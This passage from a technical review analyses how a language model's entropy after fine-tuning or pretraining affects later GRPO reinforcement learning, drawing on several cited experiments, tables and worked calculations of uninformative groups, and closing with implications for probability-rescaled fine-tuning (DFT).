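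Uninformative groups can explain why the longest-trained model did not recover during RL, but they contribute no gradient, so they could not have started its decline. Before RL, the model's average success rate implied that about 19% of groups were uninformative. In one seed, its pass@1 had fallen to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200, and the latter implies that 85% were uninformative. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay degraded the model further, but this does not explain the initial fall either. They calculated the shares of uninformative groups from success rates on test problems and did not count the groups during training.

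In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied much harder mathematics problems, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. When they retested the model, it succeeded on 0.57% of attempts. At that rate, at least 95% of groups of eight attempts are uninformative. The researchers compared GRPO from the original model with GRPO after two kinds of SFT. One used full reference solutions, and the other used the opening of a reference solution followed by a correct completion written by the model.

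| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% |
| RL only | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% |
| SFT on openings and own completions, then RL | 5.14% | 24.50% | 38.12% |
| SFT on full solutions, then RL | 2.00% | 12.37% | 33.89% |

Entropy collapsed after the SFT on openings and stayed low throughout RL. Qu and colleagues argue that the model then kept sampling near-copies of the same approach and rarely found the unusual answers that solve hard problems. Their method, POPE, shows the model these openings as hints during RL but does not train it to reproduce them. POPE reached 15.50% pass@1 and 42.53% pass@16.

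This supports the case against low entropy, but SFT also harmed the models in other ways. Both fine-tuned models ended at least 10 points below the original model on AIME 2025, where the original solved nearly half the problems in one attempt. A model that has lost some of its ability to reason will also do badly on hard problems, whatever its entropy. The study can't separate the two explanations because it has no model with equally low entropy and intact abilities.

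High entropy did not help in these experiments either. Stopping SFT early produced a high-entropy model that could not reliably write in its own style or that of the reference solutions. Qu and colleagues found that this model was also a poor starting point for RL. When they rewarded entropy directly during RL, entropy grew out of control, and the model could solve about the same share of hard problems as with ordinary RL.

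### Where lower entropy did no harm

Aphale and Liu repeated their experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and did not see the same decline. Between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data, entropy before RL fell from 0.399 to 0.185. Pass@10 after RL was 84.1% for the first checkpoint and 87.5% for the last. This model already solved 35% to 41% of the test problems in a single attempt, so it was far from the threshold at which most groups are uninformative.

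The most direct evidence that lower entropy can help comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, a different group from the one behind DFT. They pretrained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, followed by another 100 billion with more reasoning text, and changed only the loss. One change multiplied the ordinary loss on each token by

p^(1 − (1 − p)^β)

With β = 0, this is the ordinary loss. Setting β to −0.25 raises the weights slightly above 1 and gave models with lower entropy, while 0.5 lowers the weights and gave higher entropy. Two further settings left the weights at 1 and changed how training treats tokens other than the correct one. The first penalised tokens outside the model's 100 most likely, and the second rewarded incorrect tokens inside that group.

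The models were then trained with GRPO on mathematics for 1,000 steps, with 16 answers per problem. The table gives averages over six benchmarks for models with 10 and 20 billion parameters, only a small part of which are used for each token. The accuracy columns show Avg@128 at step 100 and then step 1,000, and the pass@64 columns show the final value.

| Pretraining loss | 10B accuracy | 10B pass@64 | 20B accuracy | 20B pass@64 |
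|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.44, then 14.37 | 47.52 | 25.63, then 34.79 | 65.55 |
| Lower entropy | 8.12, then 16.18 | 50.75 | 23.66, then 36.06 | 67.54 |
| Higher entropy | 8.67, then 14.49 | 49.59 | 22.04, then 32.41 | 68.03 |
| Unlikely tokens penalised | 8.95, then 16.50 | 49.87 | 25.47, then 36.02 | 67.57 |
| Likely alternatives rewarded | 9.21, then 14.74 | 49.42 | 25.56, then 34.13 | 64.57 |

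At both sizes, the lower-entropy model was behind the ordinary one at step 100 and ahead of it at step 1,000. It gained more accuracy over those steps than any other model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if low entropy predicted a worse result. The result for pass@64 is less clear, because the higher-entropy model finished slightly ahead at 20 billion parameters.

Starting entropy did not predict entropy during RL either. The higher-entropy models' entropy fell quickly early in RL, while their answers became much shorter. In tests before RL, Wu and colleagues also found that the lower-entropy models had better pass@k curves in mathematics and code, so their lower entropy had not reduced coverage. The differences after RL are mostly one to three points and come from one run per model, but the lower-entropy setting is more accurate at both sizes.

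Shen found that a large difference in entropy barely affected the result. Shen prepared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, for RL on geometry problems in three ways. Two were versions of SFT, and the third was on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger, 72-billion-parameter model.

Early in RL, entropy was between 0.10 and 0.16 for the distilled model and between 0.015 and 0.04 for the two SFT models. Before RL, the distilled model's pass@16 was 2.0 points higher than one SFT model's and 5.2 points higher than the other's. After RL, all three models were within 1.1 points of each other on pass@16, and their best accuracies were between 53.1% and 53.8%. Distillation should also have benefited from using all 2,101 training problems, while SFT used only the 807 that the larger model had solved.

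However, the experiment covered only one task, with one training run per method. Specialised methods score between 53% and 55% on the same benchmark, so there may have been little room for any starting point to do better. The experiment shows that a low-entropy start can catch up on this task, but it does not rule out that entropy matters in other cases.

Models with similar entropy before reinforcement learning can also end up with different results. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to run SFT on recorded sessions for models that complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The usual way trains only on the commands. The other also trains on the terminal's output, so the model learns to predict what each command will do.

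The two 4-billion-parameter models began GRPO with similar rewards and entropy. Entropy then fell and only partly recovered in the model trained on commands alone, while in the other it was still rising late in the run. Pass@1 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 4.5% to 5.6% for the commands-only model and from 4.4% to 7.2% for the other. At 8 billion parameters, RL lowered the commands-only model's pass@16 from 24.7% to 23.6% and raised the other model's from 22.5% to 27.0%. The standard errors, about 0.4 points for pass@1 and 1.3 for pass@16, reflect variation between repeated attempts but not between training runs.

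The better models kept more entropy after RL, but the amount of entropy did not account for the difference in results. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising the sampling temperature of the model trained on commands alone from 0.60 to 0.64, which matched the other model's entropy. No pass@k score changed by more than 0.7 points, and the model solved no additional tasks.

### Useful alternatives and noise

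These results conflict less if we consider which outputs a model loses when its entropy falls. Suppose that at the decisive step of a problem, a model picks a correct method 10% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. The other 30% is split among thirty different slips, at 1% each, and any of them ruins the answer. The table shows what happens if training removes either the slips or the correct method and rescales the remaining probabilities.

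| Model | Entropy at this step | Success rate | Uninformative groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.92 | 10% | 43% |
| Without the slips | 0.41 | 14% | 29% |
| Without the correct method | 1.77 | 0% | 100% |

Removing the slips cuts entropy by nearly four-fifths but gives RL more correct answers to reinforce, while removing the correct method leaves RL with none and hardly changes entropy. Entropy averaged over all tokens therefore doesn't show whether a change helps or harms RL.

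The other two pretraining settings fit this account. Tokens outside the 100 most likely are mostly noise, and penalising them improved accuracy after RL at both sizes. Rewarding the likely alternatives made little difference, perhaps because most of them were also wrong or differed only in wording. In the terminal experiments, the model that also learned to predict output had most of its extra entropy in the arguments, flags and file paths of commands. Changing one of these can turn a failed attempt into a successful one, whereas raising the temperature adds uncertainty everywhere.

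Aphale and Liu also tried to improve their longest-trained Qwen model with label smoothing, which trains a model to spread a small share of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. They report that this raised entropy but gave the lowest peak pass@10 of all their runs, 21.4%. They attribute this to probability moving from correct tokens to useless ones. But pass@1 before RL rose from 18.7% to 60.0%, when by their explanation it should have fallen, so the added entropy was not clearly noise. This was a single run, and neither its entropy nor its pass@1 before RL predicted its low peak pass@10.

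Halving the success rate also removes a larger fraction of the informative groups when the RL problems are harder. If training halves a success rate of 0.5 on a medium problem, the share of informative groups of eight falls from 99% to 90%, a loss of about a tenth. If it halves a success rate of 0.02 on a hard problem, the share falls from 15% to 8%, a loss of about half.

Most of the experiments follow this pattern. Low entropy went with poor results where models rarely succeeded, on the hard problems in *POPE* and with the smaller code model. It did little harm with DeepSeek-Coder or on the geometry problems, where models solved roughly 35% to 45% of problems in one attempt. The 10-billion-parameter models in the pretraining study are an exception, because lower entropy helped them even though their accuracy was only about 8% early in RL. Most of these success rates come from test problems,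 which may be easier or harder than the problems used in RL.

### What applies to probability-rescaled fine-tuning

None of these experiments trained a model with DFT. The zero-gradient calculation applies to any checkpoint, but DFT can raise or lower success rates. If the model's most likely method is correct, sharpening might raise the success rate from 60% to 95%. Two-thirds of groups of eight would then be uninformative, but only because the model already solves the problem. If that method is wrong, sharpening might lower the success rate from 10% to 1%, and the share of uninformative groups would rise from 43% to 92% on a problem the model still needs to learn.

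How often DFT has each effect depends on how many of the alternatives it removes would have led to correct answers, which nobody has measured. DFT has high single-sample accuracy but a modest pass@16, which suggests that both effects occur. If so, using DFT before RL should do the most harm on hard problems, where correct methods start out rare, and the least on problems the model already solves fairly often.

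Ordinary SFT caused the damage in the overtraining and *POPE* experiments, so those results do not directly apply to DFT. DFT gives little weight to unlikely tokens, which should prevent some of this damage. A DFT checkpoint could therefore have lower entropy than an SFT checkpoint and still be the better start for RL, as the smaller model's DFT checkpoint was in *PriFT* when judged by accuracy.

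The favourable pretraining result does not transfer to DFT either, although its loss also weights tokens by their probability. With β = −0.25, the setting that lowered entropy and improved RL, the weight stays between 1 and about 1.14. In the earlier 60/40 example, a model trained this way would still end near that split, unlike one trained with DFT. As β grows, the weight approaches p, which is DFT's weight, so DFT lies in the opposite direction from the setting that helped. The experiment shows that a model can have low entropy and still improve under RL, but its lower entropy came from a much smaller change to the loss than DFT's.
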